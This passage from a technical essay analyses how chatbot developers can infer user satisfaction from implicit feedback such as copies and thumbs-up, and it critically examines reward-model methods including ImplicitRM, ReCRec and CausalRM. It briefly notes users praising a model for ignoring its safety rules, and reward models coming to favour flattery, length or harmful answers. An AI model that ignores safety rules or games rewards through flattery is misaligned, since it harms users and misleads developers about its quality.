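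The same subtraction works for any numbers. Let S(1) equal 1 if a user would rate with an invitation and S(0) equal 1 if the user would rate without one, and let each equal 0 otherwise. Let Y equal 1 if the user's opinion of the answer is positive and 0 if it is negative. Exclusion allows the same Y to stand for the rating in both situations. Writing E for the average over all users, the share who leave a positive rating is E[Y·S(1)] with the invitation and E[Y·S(0)] without it. The difference is

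E[Y·S(1)] − E[Y·S(0)] = E[Y·(S(1) − S(0))].

Under monotonicity, S(1) − S(0) equals 1 for people who rate only when invited and 0 for everyone else. The difference is therefore the share of all users who rate only when invited and also have a positive opinion. Dividing it by the share who rate only when invited gives the proportion of that group who are satisfied:

(E[Y·S(1)] − E[Y·S(0)]) / (E[S(1)] − E[S(0)]) = (0.14 − 0.04) / (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.50.

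Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2024) use this formula for surveys in *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses*. They call the result a "local average response" and base it on assumptions like those of Imbens and Angrist.

### The link to the complier average effect

Imbens and Angrist's formula for trials with non-compliance has the same form. Suppose that offering a drug raises the share of patients who take it by 20 percentage points and the share who recover by 10 points. Exclusion means that the offer does nothing for patients who would take the drug either way, or for those who would refuse it either way. Monotonicity means that there are no defiers. Compliers are then 20 per cent of patients, and the whole improvement must come from them:

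0.10 = 0.20 × (average effect among compliers).

The drug therefore raises the recovery rate among compliers by 0.10/0.20, or 50 percentage points. In general, the complier average effect is the average effect of assignment on the outcome divided by the average effect of assignment on taking the treatment (Ding and Lu).

The invitation formula is the same ratio, with "leaves a positive rating" as the outcome. People who rate only when invited respond to an invitation with a positive rating if they are satisfied and a negative one if they are not. The invitation's effect on this outcome is therefore 1 for each satisfied person in this group and 0 for each dissatisfied one, so the average effect is the share of the group who are satisfied.

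### Whether an invitation changes the rating

Ding and Lu consider exclusion plausible in double-blind trials, where neither patients nor doctors know who received the drug. In an open trial, knowing the assignment may itself affect the patient. An invitation to rate cannot be blind, because the user has to see it. Its wording may suggest that the developer hopes for a good score, or the interruption may annoy the user.

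In the example, the estimate depends heavily on this assumption. If the invitation could change the volunteers' ratings in any way, anywhere from none to all 50 might rate positively when invited. The other 200 people would then give between 90 and 140 positive ratings, or 45 to 70 per cent of their total. Even this range covers only the ratings they give when invited, which may differ from what they think.

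In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) checked whether an incentive to participate affected the accuracy of people's answers. Norway's statistics agency surveyed a random sample of adults in 2020 about work during the COVID-19 lockdown. It offered randomly chosen groups a chance of between 0 and 10 per cent of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Participation rose from 45.7 per cent with no incentive to about 51.6 per cent with the largest. Respondents' answers about applying for unemployment benefits matched government records in 98 per cent of cases, and accuracy barely varied with the incentive. Exclusion therefore seems to have held in this survey. However, the check relied on government records, and no comparable record exists of whether someone liked a chatbot's answer.

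Payment can affect opinions more easily. *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) analyses an experiment in which Airbnb emailed guests who had not yet reviewed their stay at a property with no reviews. It offered some a $25 coupon for a review and sent the rest only a reminder. The coupon raised the share of stays with a review by 53 per cent, to 37 per cent, and the average rating fell. Negative text was also one percentage point more common in the coupon group's reviews. If the coupon stopped nobody from reviewing, about a third of that group's reviews came from guests who would not otherwise have written one. If it also left everyone else's reviews unchanged, as Fradkin and Holtz assume in their theoretical framework, negative text must have been about three points more common in these extra reviews than in the others.

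Fradkin and Holtz note that who pays for a review may matter. When the seller offers a rebate for a review, the buyer may return the favour by writing a kinder one. A chatbot that ends its answer by asking whether it helped is in a similar position to the seller, so a neutral request from the company would make the exclusion assumption easier to defend.

*Causal analysis of ordinal treatments and binary outcomes under truncation by death* (2015) applies principal stratification to survey incentives. It cites experts who argue that anyone who would respond for a small incentive would also respond for a larger one, which is monotonicity. It also mentions a theory that incentives lead people to give more accurate and complete answers. If that theory is right, exclusion fails even though the data improve.

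Exclusion doesn't guarantee honest ratings either, because someone may tap a thumb at random to make the invitation disappear. Harris and colleagues explain that such careless answers can satisfy exclusion, so they add a condition that each group answers accurately on average. If all 200 people who rate only when invited tapped at random, about 100 of their ratings would be positive, the same 50 per cent as in the example.

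### People who never rate

In the example, three quarters of users don't rate whether or not they are invited. Among invited users, 14 per cent rate positively, 11 per cent rate negatively and 75 per cent do not rate. Overall satisfaction is therefore between 14 per cent, if every non-rater is dissatisfied, and 14 + 75 = 89 per cent, if every non-rater is satisfied. These bounds don't require monotonicity, but they do assume that invited users' ratings reflect what they think. Without the invitation, the range would have been 4 to 99 per cent. Inviting more users in the same way would not narrow the range of 14 to 89 per cent, but getting a larger share of invited users to rate would.

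Satisfaction is 80 per cent among volunteers and 50 per cent among people who need an invitation, so one might guess that it is lower still among those who ignore even an invitation. Harris and colleagues extend this idea by sending several requests, each of which reaches more reluctant people. They model how answers change with reluctance and use the trend to estimate the answers of those who never respond. When they applied this method to a University of Wisconsin survey about plans to become an entrepreneur, the gap between men and women was 20 percentage points among respondents and 18 after the correction.

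The Norwegian survey shows how such a guess can go wrong. Dutz and colleagues had employment and earnings records for everyone in the sample, including non-participants. The people who joined because of a higher incentive differed even more from the non-participants than the other participants did. Reminders changed the mix of participants in the opposite direction. Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing non-participants who saw the invitation and declined from those who never saw it. The two groups' employment and earnings differed from those of participants in opposite directions. Chatbot users who close an invitation and those who leave before it appears may differ in the same way, in which case a single trend could not describe both.

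### Thumbs-up that depend on the moment

Meta's chatbot characters provide evidence from a large product. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or a heart, continue the conversation, or react in other ways. They found four patterns that made the predictions unsuitable as a direct training target:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question early in a conversation, but did react to the concrete answer that followed. The model learned to score long answers above clarifying questions.
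- Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied considerably between tasks, such as romantic role-play and making images. A model could therefore predict reactions from the task without assessing the answer.
- The model gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

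A randomised experiment would remove some of these problems. If a coin flip chooses between two answers to the same message, both groups have on average the same mix of tasks and the same earlier turns, so neither can explain a difference in reactions. But exclusion still fails if only one of the answers says "have a good night", because the coin flip then also decides who sees the farewell, which can attract a thumbs-up whatever the quality of the rest of the answer.

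A clarifying question can also affect reactions to later messages. Suppose half of users get a clarifying question and half get an immediate guess at what they meant. The question may lead to a much better final answer, but the thumbs-up for that answer comes one or two messages later. A developer who counts only reactions to the randomised message will conclude that users dislike being asked. Counting reactions over the rest of the conversation would include the thumbs-up for the answer that the question made possible.

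Nie and colleagues still used these signals when choosing which sample answers to train on. They relied mainly on the annotators' judgements and added the predictions for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation as extra scores. Both predictions agreed well with a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons.

### Praise and complaints in conversation

Users also give written feedback more often later in a conversation. Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first as praise, one of four kinds of complaint, or no feedback. The four complaints were rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, and asking for missing information. In the LMSYS conversations, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, compared with 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat the figures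 were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86. Most of the later feedback was negative. One likely reason is that satisfied people stop writing, so something is still wrong in most conversations that run long.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in a much larger set of conversations. From each collection they took 1,000 requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 at random. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others, which fits the praise for ignoring safety rules described earlier. Refusals explained few complaints, since they made up less than 3 per cent of answers in every group and were about as common before praise as before complaints. These comparisons depend on an unreliable detector, because GPT-4o-mini found only 36 per cent of the feedback that the human readers marked.

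If praise and complaints depended mainly on quality, training a model to produce more of what users praised and less of what they complained about should improve it. Liu and colleagues tried this with two small models and had GPT-4 score the results on WildBench, a set of difficult user requests. Vicuna-7B's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 with WildChat feedback. Mistral-7B started at −19.0 and barely changed with LMSYS feedback, but rose to 11.7 with feedback from WildChat, where users brought everyday tasks.

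They also tested whether the content of a complaint was useful. GPT-4o-mini wrote one new answer after reading the complaint and another from the original request alone. A reward model that could see the complaint preferred the informed answer only 48 per cent of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that the judging was at fault. They had a larger and a smaller model revise about 1,000 answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases with the complaint and 70 per cent without it. The smaller model did so in 53 per cent with it and 26 per cent without it. In cases where the larger model fixed the problem only when it had the complaint, an AI judge preferred that revision to the uninformed one just 34 per cent of the time.

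This is good evidence that complaints contain usable information, but the figures for real conversations are rough. A second AI judge decided whether a problem was resolved by checking the revision against the complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint. The judge's verdicts also agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. Agreement was much better for the deliberately inserted errors, where the complaint raised the smaller model's success rate from 43 to 78 per cent.

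Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that many complaints reflected a user's particular wishes rather than the general quality of the response. For example, someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The recipe may have been excellent, but the user had not mentioned that requirement. An AI model classified only 47.9 per cent of the feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86 per cent of its classifications in a sample.

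### When nobody randomises the answers

In an ordinary log, users' own aims affect both the questions they ask and the way they react. The whole difference between 30 and 12 per cent could arise in this way. Suppose people with work tasks copy 48 per cent of answers and people who come to chat copy 3 per cent, whatever the quality. If work tasks receive 60 per cent of the better answers but only 20 per cent of the worse ones, the copying rates are

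better answers: 0.6 × 48% + 0.4 × 3% = 30%

worse answers: 0.2 × 48% + 0.8 × 3% = 12%.

Nobody in this log is a quality-tracking reactor. The user's purpose is a confounder here because it influences both which answer the user receives and how the user reacts. Randomising the answers would remove this confounding, but the answers would still differ in length. A randomised experiment therefore still needs the exclusion assumption, and an analysis of an ordinary log must deal with both confounding and differences such as length.

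If the log records each user's purpose, the developer can compare work tasks with work tasks and chat with chat. This requires what Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call overlap: every kind of user must have some chance of encountering every kind of question and answer. They tested what happens without overlap, using a dataset of human comparisons between answers. One part contains ordinary requests for help, with answers judged for helpfulness, and the other contains attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, with answers judged for harmlessness. An expanded version adds artificial judgements so that each pair of answers is judged by both standards.

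This let them vary how often a person's aim matched the type of question, from 50 per cent, where the two were unrelated, to 100 per cent, as in the original data. They trained three kinds of reward model and gave each one the standard the person was applying as an input. When aim and question always matched in training, all three models did well on new matching cases. On mismatched cases, such as judging the helpfulness of an answer to a harmful request, their accuracy fell to just under 55 per cent, little better than guessing.

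Including some mismatched cases in the training data improved accuracy. Accuracy also improved with a design that gave each standard its own scoring component, and with a further version that penalised the model for retaining clues about the person's aim. These designs helped most when mismatched examples were few, but could not make up for having none. The models also had access to each person's aim, which a chat log does not record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their preferences, or inferring their aims from earlier conversations.

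The more thorough solution is to assign questions to people at random. This breaks the link between a person's aims and the questions they judge, but it loses much of the appeal of implicit feedback, since someone reading the answer to a stranger's question has little reason to copy it. If a developer instead randomises only the answers, users keep their own questions. The developer can then learn how medical experts react to better and worse answers to the questions they ask, but not how they would react to answers to other people's questions.

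## Reward models built on hidden groups

An ordinary chat log doesn't assign answers to users at random or record whether users were satisfied. A developer who wants to train a reward model on such a log has to decide how much weight to give each case where a user copied an answer and each case where the user didn't. ImplicitRM, the method of Wang and colleagues, assumes that every case belongs to one of four hidden groups. It estimates the probability that a case belongs to each group and uses these probabilities as weights in training.

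### Satisfied or not, active or passive

Write x for a question together with the answer the user saw. Let Y equal 1 if the user is satisfied with the answer and 0 if not. Let T equal 1 if the user is active, meaning ready to copy an answer they like, and 0 if the user is passive and would not copy even a good one. Wang and colleagues assume that the recorded reaction R is the product of the two:

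R = Y × T.

The user therefore copies only if Y and T are both 1. The log records R but not Y or T, so three of the four combinations look the same.

| Group | Satisfied (Y) | Active (T) | Copies (R) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-active | 1 | 1 | 1 | pastes a useful answer into a document |
| Negative-active | 0 | 1 | 0 | wanted something to paste, but the answer was poor |
| Positive-passive | 1 | 0 | 0 | enjoys a conversation and copies nothing |
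| Negative-passive | 0 | 0 | 0 | is bored by a conversation and copies nothing |

Each x has two unknown probabilities. The preference probability s(x), which the reward model should learn, is the probability that the user is satisfied. The readiness to react t(x), which Wang and colleagues call the action propensity, is the probability that the user is active. They assume that Y and T are independent given x, meaning that satisfied and dissatisfied users with the same question and answer are equally likely to be active. The probability of a copy is then s(x) × t(x).

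Independence could easily fail, since professionals may copy more than casual users and also be harder to please. But the assumption matters less than it seems to. In this model a dissatisfied user never copies, whether active or passive, so only the readiness of satisfied users affects the log. If t(x) is the readiness of satisfied users alone, the copying rate is s(x) × t(x) with or without independence.

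### The groups as potential reactions

An active user would copy an answer that satisfies them and leave one that does not, so R(1) = 1 and R(0) = 0, and the case is a quality-tracking reactor. A passive user would copy neither answer and is a never-reactor. The model rules out always-reactors and contrarian reactors through the strong monotonicity described earlier, since R is 0 whenever Y is 0.

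The four groups that Wang and colleagues present as an application of principal stratification amount to only two principal strata, each appearing once for users who saw a satisfying answer and once for users who did not. ImplicitRM has to infer both the stratum and whether the answer was satisfying, whereas the analyst of a drug trial knows which treatment each patient was assigned and has to infer only the stratum.

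The stratum depends on the pair of answers. If both answers would satisfy an active user, that user counts as an always-reactor for the pair, even though copying either one reflects real satisfaction.

Strong monotonicity implies that every user who copies an answer is satisfied with it. In the earlier example, 300 users copied the better answer and 120 copied the worse one. If the worse answer satisfied nobody, ImplicitRM would still treat all 420 as satisfied and be wrong about more than a quarter of them. Wang and colleagues recognise that some positive reactions are mistakes, such as misclicks, but leave these cases to future work. Habitual copying is a harder problem than misclicks because people who paste every answer into a notes file may be more common among those asking certain kinds of question.

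### Group probabilities for an uncopied answer

A copied answer belongs to the positive-active group with probability 1. For an uncopied answer, Bayes' theorem divides the probability among the other three groups:

positive-passive: s(1 − t) / (1 − st)

negative-active: (1 − s)t / (1 − st)

negative-passive: (1 − s)(1 − t) / (1 − st).

The denominator is the probability that the user doesn't copy. In practice, Wang and colleagues add a small constant to each numerator and three times that constant to the denominator, which keeps the calculation stable when st is close to 1.

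With these formulas, a user's not copying a response can count differently for different tasks. Suppose 60 per cent of users are satisfied with an answer to a factual question, and the same share with a reply in an open conversation. Satisfied users copy the response 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 5 per cent in the second.

| Group of an uncopied answer | Factual question | Open conversation |
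|---|---|---|
| Positive-passive | 13% | 59% |
| Negative-active | 78% | 2% |
| Negative-passive | 9% | 39% |

If the user doesn't copy the response, the probability that they were satisfied falls from 60 to 13 per cent for the factual answer, but only to 59 per cent for the conversation. This difference is how ImplicitRM is meant to avoid underrating good conversation, but the method works only if its estimates of readiness are about right.

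### Training two models together

ImplicitRM trains one model for s(x) and another for t(x). If the developer knew whether each user was satisfied, the preference model could minimise the ordinary loss for yes-or-no labels, which is the average of

−[Y log s(x) + (1 − Y) log(1 − s(x))].

This loss is small when the model gives a high probability to what actually happened. Since Y is hidden, Wang and colleagues replace it with a weight w, the estimated probability that the user was satisfied given whether they copied. They do the same for T with a weight v. The two losses are the averages of

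−[w log s(x) + (1 − w) log(1 − s(x))]

−[v log t(x) + (1 − v) log(1 − t(x))].

For a copied answer, both weights are 1. For an uncopied one, w is the probability of the positive-passive group and v is the probability of the negative-active group. In the conversation above, an uncopied answer would count as 59 per cent of a satisfied example and 41 per cent of a dissatisfied one.

Before training begins, a language model converts each question and answer into a list of numbers. Two small neural networks read this list, one to estimate s and the other to estimate t. The language model itself stays fixed. Each round of training then has four steps:

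1. The networks estimate s and t for a batch of cases.
2. The formulas turn these estimates into group probabilities.
3. The program treats the group probabilities as fixed numbers while it calculates the two losses. Otherwise a network could reduce its loss by changing its own targets.
4. Each network adjusts its parameters slightly to reduce its loss.

The program then repeats these steps on the next batch, using the adjusted networks. The procedure is a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard technique for fitting models with hidden variables, and is meant to make the recorded reactions as probable as possible. Wang and colleagues found that a very small learning rate, which means small adjustments in step 4, worked best. They think this is because the program then updates the group probabilities more often relative to the changes in the networks.

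Suppose users copy one kind of answer 30 per cent of the time and both networks start at 50 per cent. An uncopied answer then has a one-third probability of coming from each of the three groups. The average weight w over all cases is 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 1/3 = 0.53, so the preference and readiness estimates both move up towards 53 per cent. Further rounds of the loop bring both to about 55 per cent, where they stop because their product matches the 30 per cent copying rate.

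### What the unbiasedness theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that their preference loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. Unbiased means that, on average, the loss equals the one a developer would calculate with the true values of Y.

The proof is short. If the group probabilities are correct, w is the true probability of satisfaction given the reaction. Averaging w over copied and uncopied cases gives the overall probability of satisfaction, s(x), so the weighted loss has the same average as the ideal one. Suppose that in the example with a 30 per cent copying rate, 60 per cent of users are in fact satisfied and half of those copy. The true probability that a user who did not copy was satisfied is then 30/70, or 43 per cent, and the average of w is

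0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.43 = 0.60,

as it should be. But the loop above stopped at 55 per cent for both models, which makes this probability 35 per cent. The average of w is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.55. The loss is lowest at 55 per cent, and further training leaves the error in place.

The true group probabilities depend on the true s(x), which the developer is trying to learn. The theorem therefore shows that correct group probabilities would lead to a correct reward model, but not that training will find them. The developer also can't detect the mistake in this example from the log, because 60 × 50 per cent and 55 × 55 per cent give nearly the same copying rate.

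### ReCRec and the model of exposure

Wang and colleagues adapted their scheme from a recommender system that Lin, Zhou and colleagues described in *ReCRec* (2024). In that system, the recorded reaction is a click on an item such as a film, and the second hidden variable is exposure, meaning whether the user came across the item. A click requires both exposure and preference. An unclicked item may be one the user has seen and dislikes, one they haven't seen but would like, or one they haven't seen and would dislike. ImplicitRM uses the same formulas for the group probabilities and the same form for the two losses.

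Lin and colleagues wrote that the exposure model should differ from the preference model and include prior knowledge about exposure. They built two versions of the exposure model. In one, exposure depends only on the item, so every user has the same chance of having seen a given film. In the other, exposure depends on both user and item, but a penalty keeps the estimate close to the square root of the item's relative popularity. An item a quarter as popular as the most popular one would have an expected exposure of about 50 per cent.

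The equations alone cannot supply this difference, because they treat the two hidden variables identically. If the estimates of s and t trade places, the predicted copying rate stays the same and the two losses swap. Lin and colleagues break the symmetry by tying one model to popularity. In ImplicitRM, the two networks have the same size and take the same numbers as input, and the equations contain no separate information about readiness. Which network ends up representing preference could therefore depend on their random starting values. Popularity would help little in a chat log, where nearly every answer is new. Exposure is also hardly in doubt in a chat, although a user may not read the whole answer.

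Lin and colleagues also went further than Wang and colleagues in their theory, stating a lemma that training moves the estimated group probabilities towards the true ones. The lemma can't hold in general for flexible models, because different pairs of preference and exposure can predict the same click rate and so fit the log equally well. Lin and colleagues concede that training may not reach the optimum in practice.

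Their tests were nevertheless closer to real use than ImplicitRM's. They trained on ratings that users had given during normal use of three platforms and tested on ratings from randomised experiments, which users' own choices could not distort. The version tied to popularity ranked items better than the best competing method on all three datasets, by 1.4 to 6.6 per cent on a standard measure of the top five recommendations. These results support using the scheme for recommendations, where popularity is a clue to exposure.

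### Tests on simulated reactions

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of scored answers, using the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer, the overall scores that GPT-4 gave in UltraFeedback, and the severity of possible harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. They split each set of scores at the median to get satisfied and dissatisfied cases. The datasets don't record copying, so they simulated it. They trained the reward models on the simulated copies and compared the models' predictions on other answers with the original labels.

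The main measure of accuracy was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The "naive" model counts every uncopied answer as bad.

| Dataset | Naive model | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, and its lead over the naive model was much larger than its lead over the best competitor. But another method, SelectMix, had a smaller average absolute error on HelpSteer (0.262 against 0.292) and UltraFeedback (0.168 against 0.196).

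The original labels also contain errors, but probably too few to affect the conclusions. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an automatic error detector that flagged 3.6 per cent of the labels in HelpSteer, 6.1 per cent in UltraFeedback and 1.4 per cent in PKU-SafeRLHF. It flagged 39 and 48 per cent in two other well-known preference datasets.

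The simulation is a more serious limitation. According to the appendix of the ImplicitRM paper, a simulated user is active with probability 0.5^(1 − Y). With yes-or-no labels, this equals 1 for every satisfied user and 0.5 for every dissatisfied one. All satisfied users therefore copy at first, and the activity of the dissatisfied ones does not affect the data. The program then hides copies at random until a chosen share α of the satisfied cases still have one. The copied answers are therefore a uniform random sample of the satisfying ones, though Wang and colleagues do not say so. Every satisfied user has the same readiness, α, whatever the question. If the program instead applied the formula to the original graded scores, readiness would rise with the score, but it still would not differ between factual questions and conversation.

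If this reading is right, the tests say little about whether ImplicitRM can handle the varying readiness it was designed for. It also changes how to interpret several of the results:

- The naive model learns the copying rate, which in this simulation is α × s(x). Its scores are too low by a constant factor, but they put the answers in the right order, apart from ordinary estimation error. R² penalises the factor, which a developer who knew α could remove by dividing.
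- Many of the competing methods come from positive-unlabelled learning, which deals with data where some positive cases are marked and all others are unmarked. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results of these methods to an assumption of uniformity that varying readiness violates. Readiness did not vary here, so the explanation must lie elsewhere.
- When they froze the readiness network, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.311 to 0.219. They took this as evidence that readiness differs between answers. The frozen network may simply have been stuck at the wrong value, in which case learning one constant could have restored most of the loss.

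In another variant, Wang and colleagues set the probability of the positive-passive group to zero, so every uncopied answer counts fully as unsatisfying. By their own formulas, this makes the preference loss identical to the naive model's, yet they report an R² of 0.244 on HelpSteer for this variant and 0.118 for the naive model. (Their table and text label the two variants in opposite ways, so the correct figure may be 0.219, but that would be just as puzzling.) Either they built the variant differently from its description, or part of ImplicitRM's advantage comes from something other than the groups, such as the training settings.

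They also repeated the comparison with values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, and ImplicitRM had the highest R² at every value. On UltraFeedback, its lead over the naive model shrank from about 0.65 when a tenth of satisfied users copied to about 0.10 when nine tenths did. One would expect this if the naive model's main fault is that its scores are too low by the factor α. The experiment varies readiness between runs, whereas in a real log it would differ between answers in the same run.

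The underlying language model also gave all the methods an advantage. Wang and colleagues used FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, which was already a reward model, so the numbers it passed to the two small networks probably contained a good deal of information about preference. This advantage does not seem to explain the whole result, because ImplicitRM also outperformed the naive model when both used a general language model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, ImplicitRM reached an R² of 0.755 with Qwen3-8B, against 0.479 for the naive model, and 0.806 with the larger Qwen3-32B, against 0.613.

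### Safety scores after further training

Wang and colleagues then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to adjust two chatbots. They sent the adjusted chatbots harmful requests from three collections, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged whether each response was safe. The scores for the chatbot based on Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Collection of requests | Naive model | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
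|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.838 | 0.906 | 0.926 |
| StrongReject | 0.901 | 0.944 | 0.971 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.765 | 0.841 | 0.883 |

The ranking was the same for the other chatbot, based on Qwen3-4B, for which ImplicitRM scored 0.982, 0.987 and 0.897. The judge counted any refusal as safe, so a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score. The requests were harmful, so refusing them was usually right, but the scores don't measure whether the chatbot also became less helpful with ordinary requests.

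These tests also assume that users copy safer answers, though real users would often do the reverse. In the simulation, a user is "satisfied" if they received a less harmful answer, and only satisfied users copy. Someone who asks a chatbot how to break into a computer is more likely to copy instructions than a refusal. If safety defines the better answer, this user is a contrarian reactor. The LMSYS users who praised a model for ignoring its safety rules behaved this way. Training ImplicitRM on their reactions would teach it to reward harmful answers, because it counts every positive reaction as satisfaction with a good answer.

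### Allowing for mistaken reactions

A related method, *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), does allow for positive reactions that are wrong. Feedback such as clicks, copies and upvotes sometimes misrepresents what users prefer, and users are more likely to give it when they feel strongly. *CausalRM* addresses both problems. The paper, which shares several authors with ImplicitRM, reports gains of 49.2 per cent on WildGuardMix and 32.7 per cent on HarmBench.

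*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes another method called CausalRM, which has a different purpose. It splits a reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts, one meant to contain what matters for the score and the other meant to contain features such as length and flattery. The method addresses the exclusion problem and has no hidden groups of users. It depends on the assumption that the relevant features can be separated from the irrelevant ones.

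To correct for strong feelings, the CausalRM for user feedback weights each case with feedback by the inverse of the probability of feedback, or by a value based on that inverse. If people comment on one kind of answer a fifth of the time, each comment counts about five times. If a reaction is as rare as Meta's hearts, each one could count about a thousand times. Lin and colleagues criticise this kind of weighting because a few cases can dominate the result. The weights in ReCRec and ImplicitRM are probabilities, so they never exceed 1. In a partly simulated test, the variance of ReCRec's loss was usually less than a tenth of that with inverse weighting.

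To correct for mistaken reactions, CausalRM models how the errors arise, so its result depends on assumptions about how often they occur. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, spelled out such assumptions for an earlier method of the same type, and three of them later worked on CausalRM. Their method has two error rates. For copying, μ is the share of satisfied users who do not copy, and ν is the share of dissatisfied users who do. Both rates are the same for every case, and together they are less than 1. The copying rate for an answer is then

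(1 − μ − ν) × s(x) + ν.

Suppose the better answer in the original example satisfied everyone and the worse one satisfied nobody. The copying rates of 30 and 12 per cent then give μ = 70 per cent and ν = 12 per cent. If users copy another answer 21 per cent of the time, the formula gives s = (0.21 − 0.12)/0.18 = 0.5, so half of those users are satisfied.

The error rates also correspond to principal strata. Under ordinary monotonicity, ν is the share of always-reactors, μ is the share of never-reactors, and 1 − μ − ν is the share of quality-tracking reactors. If contrarian reactors exist, 1 − μ − ν is the share of quality-tracking reactors minus the share of contrarian ones. The condition that the error rates add up to less than 1 therefore means that quality-tracking reactors outnumber contrarian ones. ImplicitRM is the special case where ν is zero but μ can vary with the question and answer.

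Li and colleagues build the correction into the loss. Let L₁ be the loss if the user is satisfied and L₀ the loss if not. The method replaces the loss for a copied answer with

[(1 − ν)L₁ − μL₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

and the loss for an uncopied answer with

[(1 − μ)L₀ − νL₁] / (1 − μ − ν).

With the rates above, a copy contributes 4.9 L₁ − 3.9 L₀ and a missing copy contributes 1.7 L₀ − 0.7 L₁. Satisfied users copy 30 per cent of the time, so their average contribution is L₁, and the same calculation with dissatisfied users' own copying rate gives L₀. The correction therefore makes the loss unbiased if the error rates are right.

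To find the rates, Li and colleagues assume that the data include at least one case certain to be positive and one certain to be negative, though nobody needs to know which cases these are. The highest reaction rate must then be 1 − μ and the lowest ν. They consider this assumption easy to satisfy among thousands of ratings.

For copying, the greater difficulty is the assumption that the error rates are the same for every case. In the earlier example, users copied 90 per cent of the better spreadsheet answers and 40 per cent of the worse ones, but only 15 per cent of the better conversational replies and 5 per cent of the worse ones. Suppose again that the better answers satisfy everyone and the worse ones nobody. The highest and lowest copying rates give μ = 10 per cent and ν = 5 per cent. The formula then estimates that the better conversational replies satisfied only (0.15 − 0.05)/0.85,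 or 12 per cent, of users, and that the worse spreadsheet answers satisfied 41 per cent. Assuming constant error rates therefore underrates conversation again, which ImplicitRM was meant to prevent.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, argue that error rates vary from case to case, since people agree about an answer that ignores a clear instruction but disagree about two reasonable answers with different strengths. When they replaced the individual error rates in their method with a single rate, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100. They had simulated errors with varying rates, so the experiment shows how much a single rate can worsen predictions when rates vary, but not how much rates vary among real users. Individual rates are also harder to estimate. Pan and colleagues note that noisy feedback alone generally does not identify them, and their method needs a small set of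 reliable labels.

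## Why reaction logs alone do not determine preference

ImplicitRM has no reliable labels, so it has to learn both preference and readiness to react from the log of who copied what. In general this is impossible, even with an unlimited log and a model whose assumptions are all true.

### Preferences that fit the same log

Write p(x) for the copying rate, the share of users who copy the answer when they see question and answer x. With enough data, a developer can measure p(x) as precisely as they like. But each record contains only a question, an answer and whether the user copied it, so the log has no further information about preference. In the model of Wang and colleagues,

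p(x) = s(x) × t(x),

where s(x) is the preference probability and t(x) is the readiness to react.

If at least some users copy an answer, s(x) can take any value from p(x) to 1, with t(x) = p(x)/s(x). This t(x) is a valid probability because s(x) is at least as large as p(x), and the product s(x)t(x) equals p(x). The value of s(x) can be chosen separately for each answer, so every preference function between p(x) and 1 fits the log perfectly. Values below p(x) are impossible because they would require a readiness t(x) above 100 per cent.

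Suppose users copy answer A 60 per cent of the time and answer B 10 per cent of the time. Here are four explanations that fit both rates:

| Explanation | Satisfied with A | Satisfied users who copy A | Satisfied with B | Satisfied users who copy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every satisfied user copies | 60% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Everybody is satisfied | 100% | 60% | 100% | 10% |
| Users like both equally | 80% | 75% | 80% | 12.5% |
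| Users prefer B | 60% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The developer cannot tell from the logs which answer people prefer. More users would give more precise copying rates, but the share of satisfied users could still be anywhere from 60 to 100 per cent for A and from 10 to 100 per cent for B. The developer can rank two answers with certainty only if everybody copies one of them, because then everybody must be satisfied with it.

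The first row is the naive model, which counts every uncopied answer as bad. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, warn that this solution explains the data perfectly but is not the one they want. The reward model in the second row fits the log equally well, but it gives every answer the same score, so it is useless for training a chatbot.

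### Exchanging preference and readiness

Developers usually fit a model of this kind by choosing the functions that make the recorded reactions most probable. The logarithm of that probability is called the log-likelihood, and each case contributes

R log[s(x)t(x)] + (1 − R) log[1 − s(x)t(x)],

where R is 1 if the user copied and 0 if not. The two functions appear only as a product, so exchanging them leaves the log-likelihood unchanged. Even a developer who somehow knew both functions exactly could not learn from the log which was preference and which was readiness.

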